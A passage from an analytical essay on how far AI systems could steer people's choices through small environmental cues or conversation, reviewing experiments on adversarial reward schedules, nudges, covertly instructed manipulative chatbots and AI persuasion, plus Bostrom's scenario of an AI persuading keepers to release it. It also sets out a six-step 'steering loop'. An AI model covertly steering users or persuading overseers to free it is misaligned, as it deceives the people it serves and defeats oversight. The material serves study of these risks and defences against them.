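In the first experiment, 41 percent of participants gave up the sure dollar when they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 percent when they believed that a random wheel had set the contents. In the second experiment, the figures were 42 to 45 percent and 15 percent. Participants who gave up the dollar did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who kept it did, so believing in the prediction was not enough by itself. Naito and Shirado think some people treated their own choice as a sign of what the AI had already predicted. In imagined situations such as a job interview, predictions by a human expert had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by an AI.

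These experiments show what people do when they believe an AI has predicted their choice. They don't measure how predictable people are, because no AI actually predicted anything. In a final experiment with five rounds, the supposed AI made the same prediction every round. When it predicted that people would take both boxes, more of them did so over time, which made the "prediction" more accurate. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. But those participants also kept finding the second box empty, so they may simply have learned to take the guaranteed dollar.

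### What would count as success

The most direct test would use small decisions that people make repeatedly. Every day for several months, a coin flip could determine whether someone gets a warm or a curt greeting before she orders lunch. The system would have to predict how much each greeting would change her chance of ordering the soup, and do so more accurately than if it assumed she responds as the average person does. Its predictions would also have to hold for lunches not in its data, because it is easy to find chance patterns in a large amount of past data.

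People choose a first job only once, so predictions about that choice can't be tested by repeating it with the same person. Instead, the system could select in advance a group of people it predicts would choose the hospital after a warm greeting and the bank after a curt one. Researchers would then flip a coin to decide which greeting each person gets. Suppose 95 percent choose the hospital after a warm greeting and only 5 percent after a curt one. Then at most 5 percent of the group would choose the hospital after a curt greeting, and at most 5 percent would choose the bank after a warm one, so the greeting must determine the choice for at least 90 percent. This would show that the system correctly predicted how nearly all of them would respond to either greeting, even though each person received only one.

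The researchers would also need to try the greetings on people the system had not picked. If they responded just as strongly, the system would have found a powerful greeting without any special information about individuals.

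## How far small changes in surroundings can steer choices

Even a butler that could predict a woman's response to any greeting would still have to find one that changed her decision. It could look for one by trial and error, and run most of the trials on a model of her instead of on her. This procedure, the steering loop, has six steps:

1. Build a model of the person from what she has done before.
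2. Generate variants of something the system controls, such as a greeting or the order of a list.
3. Use the model to simulate how she would respond to each variant.
4. Pick the variant that does most for the target decision, and use it.
5. Observe what she does.
6. Update the model and start again.

A waiter who learns which dessert to mention to each regular does much the same, but he tries only a few variants, all on real customers, whereas a machine could quickly simulate thousands. Researchers have run most of this process in simple games, where it worked well. Field trials of small influences, mostly without this process, have found much weaker effects.

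### A program that hides rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had people repeatedly choose between two squares on a screen. After each choice, a smiley face meant they had won a cent and a sad face meant they had won nothing. A program decided before each round which squares would pay. Its aim was to get people to choose one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it could not simply pay people for choosing the target.

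The researchers first trained a small neural network, with no more than ten units, to imitate 484 people who had played the game without an adversary. They then trained the program against this network, because training it against real people would have taken far too long. Finally, the program played against 157 new people. The network was no longer being trained, but its state changed with each person's choices and winnings, and the program used that state to decide where to put the next rewards.

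People chose the target square 70 percent of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. The program tended to reward the target when a player was about to choose it, and to reward the other square when the player was not about to choose that one. Players saw only the result of the square they chose, so they missed many of the other square's rewards. Some simulated players tried the other square, won nothing and went straight back to the target. The program learned to put a reward on the other square just after they left it.

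The players' preference was reasonable given what they had seen. The program had steered them mainly by controlling their evidence, as someone could steer the woman by introducing her to nurses on their good days and bankers on their bad ones. A butler that controls only the greeting has far fewer ways to steer a choice.

The program also depended on having the right model of the chooser. When the researchers tested it on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward, the algorithm chose the target option only 55.2 percent of the time. A program trained to exploit Q-learning reached 73.4 percent against that algorithm but 58.1 percent against the model that imitated humans.

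Another of their experiments is closer to a nudge, because the program could change only the order of the shapes participants saw. Participants had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The program had no information about individual participants. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when participants were more likely to slip, but spread them out so that participants would not become alert. Participants made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The difference is reliable but small, at about two extra errors in 350 rounds.

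The third experiment was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a participant received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the program. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the program set how much to return. A version trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It learned this pattern in training, without instructions to build trust and then exploit it, and it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid random amounts. A version trained to equalize the two players' total earnings produced a smaller gap between their earnings than random repayments did.

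Some people may be easier to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small networks to people's behaviour in two such tasks. They found that a person's usual pattern of choices predicted how far an adversary would disrupt parts of it, with a correlation of −0.60. A steerer could use this to pick targets, or a monitor could use it to notice that a person is being steered. But if disruption means change from the usual pattern, random error in measuring that pattern would produce some negative correlation by itself.

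### Two lessons from one competition

The game with the two squares came from the Choice Engineering Competition, which *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) had announced the year before. Entrants had to bias people's choices over 100 rounds, again with 25 rewards for each option. The organizers wanted to know whether "choice engineers", who use mathematical models of learning, would beat "choice architects", who use psychological rules of thumb.

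There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards, too many to test on people, but an engineer can search among them using a model of how players learn. Dan and Loewenstein tested schedules on simulated players that followed Q-learning. With a simple schedule that put the target option's rewards first and the other option's last, the players chose the target 55 percent of the time. A schedule optimized for Q-learning raised that to 64 percent, but one optimized for a different model of learning reached only 53 percent, slightly less than the simple schedule.

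Two papers from the competition came out in 2025, and they seem to contradict each other. The organizers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein), concludes that choice engineering was the most successful method. According to the AlphaGalileo press release *Beyond intuition*, the best schedule relied on CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, such as following trends and repeating earlier choices. It significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning and on intuition alone.

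*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that an algorithm called RaCaS beat every other entry in a contest to steer people's choices. It was based on the idea that people like to discover a pattern and dislike losing it. RaCaS at first rewarded every second choice of the target option, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. If a player chose the other option, the pattern stopped until the player went back to the target. Players chose the target 69.8 percent of the time.

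The papers probably differ because they cover different parts of the competition. In the static track, entrants fixed the rewards in advance, while in the dynamic track an algorithm could respond to each player's choices. RaCaS was a dynamic entry, but its designers also entered static schedules based on intuition. One designer says in *Behind RaCaS*, on Springer Nature Communities, that the best of these got about 64 percent and was not significantly different from the static winner. If the organizers' conclusion concerns the static track, a model-based schedule could have won there while RaCaS did better overall. The accounts still differ about how clear the static win was, perhaps because the press release compares the winner with all the intuition-based schedules together.

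Neither result settles whether models or psychological principles are better for steering people, because RaCaS differed from the static winner both in the idea behind it and in being able to react. A fairer comparison would be between RaCaS and a dynamic algorithm built on an accurate model of human choice. Dezfouli and colleagues had already built a similar algorithm for the same game, and it got 70 percent, almost exactly what RaCaS got, though from different participants. So a good psychological idea seems to have done as well as a trained network. A superintelligent system would presumably use both, since they are easy to combine. It could use a principle to decide what kinds of variant to try and a model to choose among them.

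The 70 percent figure from this game is much harder to apply to a choice of job. Players got 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each reward. Those who faced RaCaS won about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have earned by clicking at random. Among them, people who divided their choices roughly equally won 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest, so being steered cost a typical player about three cents. Players also had no reason to prefer either option at the start, no one to consult and no source of evidence except the algorithm. The woman choosing between two jobs may be nearly undecided, but she has friends to consult, rent to consider and a week to decide.

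Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that behavior in a laboratory may not reflect real decisions. They still think 69.8 percent may be a lower bound on what RaCaS could do, because they made several design choices arbitrarily and could improve them. That lower bound is plausible for this game, but it does not extend to decisions people care about.

### Nudges outside the laboratory

The largest collection of evidence on nudges seemed at first to show that they work well. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43. The statistic d is the difference in average outcomes between people who were nudged and people who were not, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. An effect of this size would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50 percent to about 67 percent.

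But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published studies can be far too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with models of this selection. They estimated an effect of d = 0.04, which would raise 50 percent to just under 52 percent. Using only the most precise result from each study gave 0.11. Taken together, the data were about equally likely whether or not nudges had an average effect, so the paper's title does not mean that the average was shown to be zero. But for nudges that only provide information, they found strong evidence against an average effect.

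Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and also got small averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They pointed out that the effects varied widely. Even if publication bias was severe and the average was only 0.08, 95 percent of effects would fall between −0.92 and 1.08, though publication bias could itself have caused much of that variation. They do expect defaults to have large and fairly consistent effects. In another review, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, 14 results on defaults averaged d = 0.58, with a wide margin of error. This fits the large effect of automatic enrolment in the savings plan described earlier.

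Large government trials provide a better test because they don't need a striking result to get published. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) compared nudges in academic journals with 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies. The trials covered 23 million people. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* that the academic nudges raised the share of people doing what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the units' nudges. DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the gap to selective publication and small academic samples.

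Even 1.4 points may be slightly too high. Maier and colleagues found what they call suggestive evidence that the units' reports left out some unfavourable results, especially nudges that backfired. However, a model that assumed no such omissions also fitted the data reasonably well.

Some critics think that none of these averages means much. The blog Data Colada argues that averaging results from such different studies makes no sense, with or without a correction for bias, and *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) makes the same objection to the 8.7 points. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) similarly says that an average does not tell us the effect of any specific intervention. This matters for the butler because it needs only a nudge that works on this woman this morning, whatever the average effect.

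A low average therefore does not show that such a butler would fail. But its success would be easier to argue for if almost any small change in surroundings moved people a long way, because it would hardly need to search. Apart from defaults, the field trials suggest that most small changes do very little, so the butler would have to find rare exceptions.

### Judges before lunch

The best-known evidence that food affects serious decisions comes from "Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions" (2011), by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. They studied more than 1,000 rulings by Israeli parole boards whose judges took two food breaks a day. Judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session, almost none at the end, and about 65 percent again after the break.

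If the breaks caused this, it is the closest thing we have to Petrov's porridge. Experienced professionals were making decisions that mattered a great deal to someone else, and whether they had eaten was irrelevant to whether a prisoner deserved parole. A clerk who understood the pattern could have helped a prisoner just by rescheduling his hearing.

However, nobody randomly assigned the cases to hearing times. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers, who usually do worse, tended to come last. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

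Andreas Glöckner (2016) showed that the judges' planning could also explain part of the drop in favourable rulings before breaks. Favourable rulings took longer on average. If judges avoid starting a case that looks long just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be short ones, which are more likely to be refusals. His simulations suggested that the original analysis had overestimated the effect of the breaks, but they did not rule out an effect.

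The size of the effect is itself a reason to doubt it. If a missed snack reduced the rate of parole from 65 percent to nearly zero, hunger would disrupt most offices every day before lunch, and people would have noticed long ago. A much smaller effect remains possible. But the study could not separate the effect of eating from that of resting, and it provides no evidence on whether porridge and eggs affect decisions differently. Testing that would require randomly assigning decision-makers different breakfasts and comparing their decisions.

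### What searching through variants adds

Ordinary trials usually test a few nudges. The steering loop can search through thousands and keep only the most promising, so their effect could be much larger than the average found in trials.

Suppose the system has N greetings. Each raises or lowers the woman's chance of choosing the hospital, and the effects follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ percentage points. The system's predictions of these effects have a correlation of r with the true effects, so r is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are worthless.

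If a greeting's prediction is z standard deviations above the average prediction, its true effect is on average r·σ·z. The system picks the greeting with the highest z. On average, the highest of N independent draws from a bell curve is m(N) standard deviations above the mean, where m(100) is about 2.5 and m(10,000) is about 3.9. So

expected effect of the best-looking greeting ≈ r × σ × m(N).

With σ at 2 percentage points, the formula gives these effects:

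| Greetings considered | r = 0.3 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 10,000 | 2.3 points | 7.0 points |

Improving prediction increases the effect more than adding greetings to the list. Tripling r triples the effect, while considering a hundred times as many greetings increases it by only about half. A million greetings would raise m(N) only to about 4.9. The greeting with the highest predicted effect will also tend to have a smaller effect than predicted. If the predictions vary as much as the true effects do, a system with an r of 0.3 would predict an effect of almost 8 points for its top choice among 10,000 greetings, but the actual effect would be 2.3 points.

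If σ is 2 points, small influences cannot give a system control over a single decision. Even with perfect predictions and 10,000 greetings to choose from, it could raise an even chance only to about 58 percent, so the woman would still have about a 42 percent chance of choosing the bank. The effect could still matter a great deal across a population, since it would add about 8 nurses for every hundred undecided people. With a σ of 10 points and an r of 0.9, the same search would raise an even chance to about 85 percent.

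The calculation makes several assumptions, and most of them favour the system:

- *The greetings are independent.* Ten thousand versions of "good morning" have very similar effects, so they may be worth only a few dozen independent ones.
- *Predictions are as good for unusual greetings as for ordinary ones.* A search favours unusual variants, for which the model has the least data. Dezfouli and colleagues warn about this problem. Their program got 76.4 percent of choices from the imitation of humans but 70 percent from real people, although they think differences between the groups of participants may explain the gap.
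- *The effects follow a bell curve.* A few greetings with exceptionally large effects would make searching more profitable than the formula suggests. Among nudges in general, defaults may be such exceptions.
- *The average greeting has no effect, and the woman does not react to being steered.* She might start to resist if the greetings became strange.

The formula also covers only one pass through the loop. If the butler can greet her every morning before she decides, the effects might add up, or she might get used to the greetings. The butler could also improve its predictions by watching how she responds, but a choice of job gives it far less feedback than a hundred rounds of a game.

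### Why averages may hide a larger spread

Nobody has measured σ for greetings, and the evidence on nudges gives only a rough idea of it. New Economics Papers (2025) lists a review of earlier meta-analyses that found an average effect of 0.063 after correcting for publication bias, with a standard deviation between effects of 0.129. If these figures are on the same scale as d, the standard deviation corresponds to about 5 percentage points when the choice is otherwise even. But the review covers very different interventions in different places, so we would expect the average effects of a list of greetings for one woman to vary less.

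Their effects on her could vary much more, since an average can hide opposite effects on different people. If a cheerful greeting would switch ten people in a hundred to the hospital and ten others to the bank, a system that could tell them apart would use it only on the first ten, and ten more people would choose the hospital. If another greeting worked on a different ten, the system could switch them too, and with enough greetings it might switch nearly everyone.

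This is the best reason to think that field trials underestimate what a superintelligent system could do. It holds only if different greetings work on different people. If every greeting works only on the same few undecided people, a longer list of greetings adds little. The system would also have to know who will respond to which greeting, and the simulated copies of people described earlier are still poor at predicting this.

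For human experts, r may be close to zero even for average effects. In "Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science" (2021), Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 programmes for encouraging exercise on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Some included small payments, so they were not all nudges. About 45 percent of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9 to 27 percent, but outside judges could not predict which would work best. An AI system might predict better, and this would be fairly easy to test.

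### Measuring the spread and the predictions

An experiment could measure both unknowns. Researchers would choose an ordinary decision with real consequences, such as whether to sign up for a training course, and write 200 short greetings for the page that offers it. The system would record its prediction for each greeting before any visitors saw the greetings. The researchers would then randomly assign one greeting to each visitor.

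If about half of visitors sign up, showing each greeting to 2,500 people would measure its sign-up rate with a standard error of about one percentage point. Testing 200 greetings would therefore take half a million visitors. After subtracting chance variation, the researchers could estimate σ for average effects and see how well the predictions matched those effects.

A simpler experiment would test only the result of the search, by giving one group the greeting the system rated best and another group one picked at random. About 800 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 7 points, while detecting a difference of 1.5 points would take about 17,000 per group.

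The researchers could test whether knowing the individual matters by adding a group in which the system picks a greeting for each person. If this group signed up no more often than people who all got the best single greeting, knowing the individuals would not have helped the system. If personal greetings raised the rate from 50 percent to 80 while the best common greeting raised it only to 53, we could infer very little from the field trials' low averages about what the butler could do.

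## How far conversation with an AI can steer choices

A butler that talks with the woman about the two jobs all week has more ways to influence her than one that only greets her. It can decide which facts to mention, how long to dwell on the hospital and which doubts about the bank to raise, and it hears each reply before choosing what to say next. Researchers have measured how much AI systems influence people in conversation, and some of the effects are far larger than those of most nudges in field trials. But Petrov's cook used only a bowl of porridge, while an assistant may use thirty arguments to win someone over. To learn about the cook from these studies, we have to ask how much the AI had to do to get each effect.

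### Choosing a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books shown to participants to be the sponsored ones. Because these books were on average no better or worse than the others, people would have picked one about 20 percent of the time without any promotion. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest chatted with one of five AI models, which looked up books for them.

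| What the system did | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, AI told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, AI told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named any books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of their answers that were right, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

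Showing the sponsored books first in the chat, a small variation, raised their share about 7 points above chance. Putting them at the top of the search page raised it by about 2 points, which could be luck. Telling the AI to promote them raised it by 41 points, as the AI then argued for particular books. The chat format can't explain this larger effect, since merely placing the books first worked about as well in search as in chat.

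The AI did this in every description. It wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, praised it warmly and connected it with what the person had said she liked. It gave the alternatives a flat sentence or two, or added a caveat. The conversations with the most caveats and the flattest descriptions of rival books were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice, but this is only a correlation because the AI picked its own tactics each time. It rarely made anything up. A butler could also make the bank sound less appealing without telling the woman anything false.

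The warning and labels lowered the share by less than 6 points, and this difference could also be chance. A shopper who sees a label learns that someone wants to sell her the book, but not what the AI has left out about the other four. When the AI had instructions to hide its intent, only 14.6 percent of participants reported noticing any bias. But with those instructions, these models also promoted the books less heavily, and their effect above chance fell by half.

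After choosing, participants could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI had produced real conviction. Even after learning which books the AI had promoted, only about 5 percent of the people it had tried to persuade changed their minds about keeping theirs. But most people gave up their book for a dollar, when the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so they can't have cared much which one they had picked, and presumably cared less than the woman does about her job.

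### An aim without any tricks

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, used more serious but imaginary decisions. Their 233 participants rated four ways of dealing with a financial or emotional problem, discussed the problem with an assistant, and rated the options again. One option was good and three were harmful, such as buying an unnecessarily expensive product or blaming oneself for a quarrel. Some participants got a neutral assistant, some got one with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and some got one with the same aim and a set of psychological tactics, including charm and guilt trips.

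In the financial problems, about 60 percent of the ratings shifted towards a harmful option after a conversation with either manipulative assistant, compared with about a third after the neutral one. In the emotional problems, the figures were about 42 and 13 percent. The tactics made no clear difference, but the experiment was small and could have missed a moderate effect. Most people who had talked to a manipulative assistant still called it helpful.

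Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind found something similar in a much larger study, with 10,101 participants in Britain, America and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or compared two food supplements. The researchers told one version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro to pursue a covert goal using manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. They gave another version the goal without instructions to use those cues, and told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards that argued for one side.

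In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of replies contained a manipulative cue when the model had instructions to use them, and 8.8 percent did when it had only the goal. The version instructed to use the cues was not significantly better at changing people's views on policy or getting them to sign a petition, but it did better on one measure of belief in finance and on both in health. People tended to change their views less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. Guilt may have put them off, or the model may have used it with people who were already resisting.

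Both experiments suggest that an AI with a goal can steer people's choices without using most manipulative tactics. But neither tested a small influence. Participants in the DeepMind experiments exchanged at least five messages with a model that argued for one side throughout.

### Debaters with a word limit

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI-generated content could be as effective as human-written content in experiments. A few months later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reported that AI was more persuasive than some of the best arguers they could find. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an unseen partner who tried to win them over to it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.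 These debaters had voted on which positions to argue for and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI models shifted it even further. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. These debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. The researchers also handicapped the AI by making it write messages about as short as a debater's, and about as slowly.

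| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

The handicapped AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than 2 points. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the handicapped one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive a group was. The number of accurate claims accounted for less of it, and people could hardly tell which claims were false.

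The handicap changed both length and speed, so we can't tell which mattered, and the link with claims is a correlation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) supports the link with an earlier series of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with 19 models whose instructions were randomly varied. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to reframe an issue in terms of people's moral values did worse than those given no particular strategy. The emphasis on facts also made the models less accurate, but the false claims don't seem to explain the larger shift, since telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

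The AI's advantage extended to persuading people to donate money. In the 2026 experiments, professional fundraisers for Save the Children increased the average amount people donated out of a one-pound bonus by 7 pence, while an AI increased it by 21 pence. The donations were real, although the donors had only just received the money.

A butler that could do all this would strongly influence the woman. But it would have to talk to her about the hospital for 15 minutes, and she would know that it had.

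### Picking the best of twenty replies

The 2025 experiments also included something close to the steering loop. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the trained model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

This raised the effect by 2.3 points for models the researchers had adapted for conversation themselves, and by 0.6 points for commercial models such as GPT-4.5. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter much. According to the selection formula, searching 10,000 replies instead of 12 or 20 would only slightly more than double these gains if the predictions were equally good. The gains also did not come from small variations alone, since the replies chosen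 from the adapted models contained more factual claims.

Giving the AI information about the person it was talking to made it only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave it the person's initial opinion and her explanation of it, and in some versions also nine facts about her, such as her age and party. This personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than 1 point.

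Others have found larger effects. In "On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4" (2025), Francesco Salvi and others had people debate either each other or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it had no reliable advantage. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than untailored ones. Akbulut and colleagues think such results may conflict partly because researchers mean different things by personalization. The word can mean adjusting the tone to someone's personality or responding to a reason they have just given.

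None of these systems knew people well. A person's party and age reveal much less than the butler knew about how one woman responds to warmth, so the low figure of 0.43 points is little guide to how much such knowledge would help. It does show that AI systems achieved most of their political persuasion without it. Tailoring may have mattered more with books, because tastes in books vary, while a good argument for a policy can work on almost anyone.

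### Finishing someone's sentences

An AI can also influence people's opinions by suggesting words as they write. In "Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views" (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and favoured one answer. These people tended to favour the same answer, both in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

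Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in "Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues." Most participants did not notice the assistant's bias, and warning them about it did not stop their attitudes from shifting. The suggestions also influenced people more than reading similar material did. A person who accepts half a sentence from the assistant and finishes it has to supply a reason for it, and may come to believe that reason.

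Each suggestion is only a few words long and easy to ignore, so it is closer to the porridge than a long argument is. If the woman drafts a letter to her sister about the two jobs, a butler could complete "What I'd like about the hospital is" more readily than "What worries me about the hospital is". But unlike a warm "good morning", the suggestions carry opinions, and they all favor the same side.

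### How much further a superintelligent system could go

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), lists social manipulation among six skills that could give an AI great power if it far surpassed humans at them. He uses the term to mean modelling people's psychology and persuading them. The skill matters because it gives access to what other people control. An AI confined to one computer could talk its keepers into releasing it, recruit supporters with money and laboratories, and persuade governments to adopt its plans. Bostrom thinks people are roughly the least intelligent creatures that could have built a technological civilization, so he expects that an AI could become far more persuasive than the best human persuaders.

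Average effects are a poor guide to this danger, because an AI that wants to escape needs to persuade only one keeper. Suppose a hundred people could release it, and it has a 5 percent chance of persuading each. If the attempts are independent, it has a more than 99 percent chance of persuading at least one. In practice, someone would probably report an early attempt, but the AI could also start with whoever seemed easiest to persuade. The butler, by contrast, has to steer this particular woman, so a method that works on one person in twenty will usually fail.

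The debaters' results are one of several reasons to expect the influence of conversation to stop well short of control. Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament moved people only 2.5 points further than random members of the public did. World-class debaters moved them about one point further still, and the handicapped AI matched them after their coaching. If skill made a large difference in short text conversations, we would expect wider gaps. Perhaps nobody has yet tried the right methods, but people have long had strong reasons to look for them.

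Adding more information won't make an AI more persuasive indefinitely either, because people have to read it. The unrestricted AI wrote around 1,900 words in a typical conversation, which takes about 8 minutes to read, and conversations lasted about 14 minutes. Tripling the number of claims from 12 to 37 was associated with a gain of about 4 points. Tripling it again would exhaust most readers, even if it brought the same gain. Participants were also paid for their time, which gave them more reason to keep reading than someone who has just come home from work.

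Making models bigger adds little to their persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adds about 1.6 points. At that rate, doubling the effect of the most persuasive combination they could estimate, 15.9 points, would take a ten-billion-fold increase. But two versions of GPT-4o that probably used the same amount of computing power differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently after the initial training. We therefore can't use the trend with size to predict how persuasive a new kind of training would make a model, let alone how persuasive a superintelligent system would be if it designed its own training.

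People can also learn to resist. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. Some saw an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics as they appeared, explained how they worked and named the aim they might serve. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the AI's aim. The interface worked much better than the "Sponsored" labels, perhaps because it showed people what the AI was doing in the sentence they had just read. However, it looked for recognized tactics such as flattery and appeals to authority, so it would not have flagged anything in an even-handed conversation that began with a well-chosen greeting.

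In all of these experiments, people talked to one partner and then decided, without consulting a friend or an AI with the opposite aim. In ordinary life, people can also get competing advice. The woman can ask her sister, who has worked in a bank. This protects her only if the butler doesn't also choose whom she meets, or when.

The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, most of them about ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared. This is more reassuring about opinions than about decisions, because a person only has to stay persuaded until she signs. The people who gave to Save the Children were no more generous than others when they got another pound months later, but the charity still had the first donation.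 A butler that knew when the woman had to answer the hospital could talk to her the evening before, so that the effect had little time to fade.

All of these were one-off tasks with an unfamiliar AI, and it is hard to say whether they overstate or understate the influence of an AI that someone knows well. Someone who has lived with an AI butler for years may trust it more than a chat window, or she may know its habits well enough to notice when it is nudging her. Salvi and colleagues point out that their sponsored books were chosen at random. An advertiser who matched books to readers might have done better than 61 percent.

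On balance, the ceiling seems real when a stranger argues with someone for fifteen minutes. It is much less certain for a system that could choose the moment, return every day and manage what else a person hears. Such a system would not need to be much more eloquent than existing ones. But its influence would depend on constant effort, and the experiments so far give little support to the idea that it could get the same results from a greeting.

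### Keeping the arguments fixed

An experiment on very small variations in conversation would have to stop the AI from arguing at all. Suppose a volunteering scheme offers each applicant a choice between two about equally attractive six-month placements, and applicants have agreed to take part in research on how people choose. For each applicant, a secret coin flip decides which placement the AI will try to steer them towards. Everyone gets the same facts about both placements in the same words, and no recommendation. The AI can choose only the greeting, the small talk and the order of a few fixed questions.

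If the AI can steer people this way, more of them will pick a placement when it is the target than when it is not. Readers who did not know the targets would try to guess them from the transcripts. If they often guessed right, the AI had probably recommended a placement after all, perhaps by praising nurses. Another group of applicants would talk to an AI that was free to argue for its target, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same decision.

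If open argument moved applicants by 30 points and small talk moved them by 1, the woman would have much more to fear from her butler's arguments than from its small talk, at least until a more capable system was tested the same way. If small talk alone moved applicants by 20 points, and the readers could not tell which placement the AI was steering them toward, a warning about persuasive arguments would not protect her from that influence.

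## How a system that cannot avoid influencing people could refrain from steering them

An AI that talks with applicants about volunteering has to open the conversation somehow, and its opening may affect how many of them choose a particular placement. Its makers could tell it not to steer anyone, but that would not determine which opening it should use. Armstrong proposed indifference, which means giving no weight to the foreseen effects on people's decisions, but he left the exact definition for later.

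### The indifferent butler's sums

Suppose Petrov's butler scores each breakfast by adding points for how much Petrov enjoys the food to 100 times the chance that he will not report the missiles. Petrov enjoys eggs slightly more than porridge, but porridge makes him less likely to report the missiles.

| Breakfast | Enjoyment | Chance of no report | Ordinary score | Score with the chance fixed at 0.6 |
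|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | 10 | 0.6 | 10 + 60 = 70 | 10 + 60 = 70 |
| Porridge | 8 | 0.9 | 8 + 90 = 98 | 8 + 60 = 68 |

An ordinary butler serves porridge because it has the higher score, 98. An indifferent butler knows both chances but uses the same one to score both breakfasts. The scores then differ only because Petrov enjoys eggs more, so this butler serves eggs.

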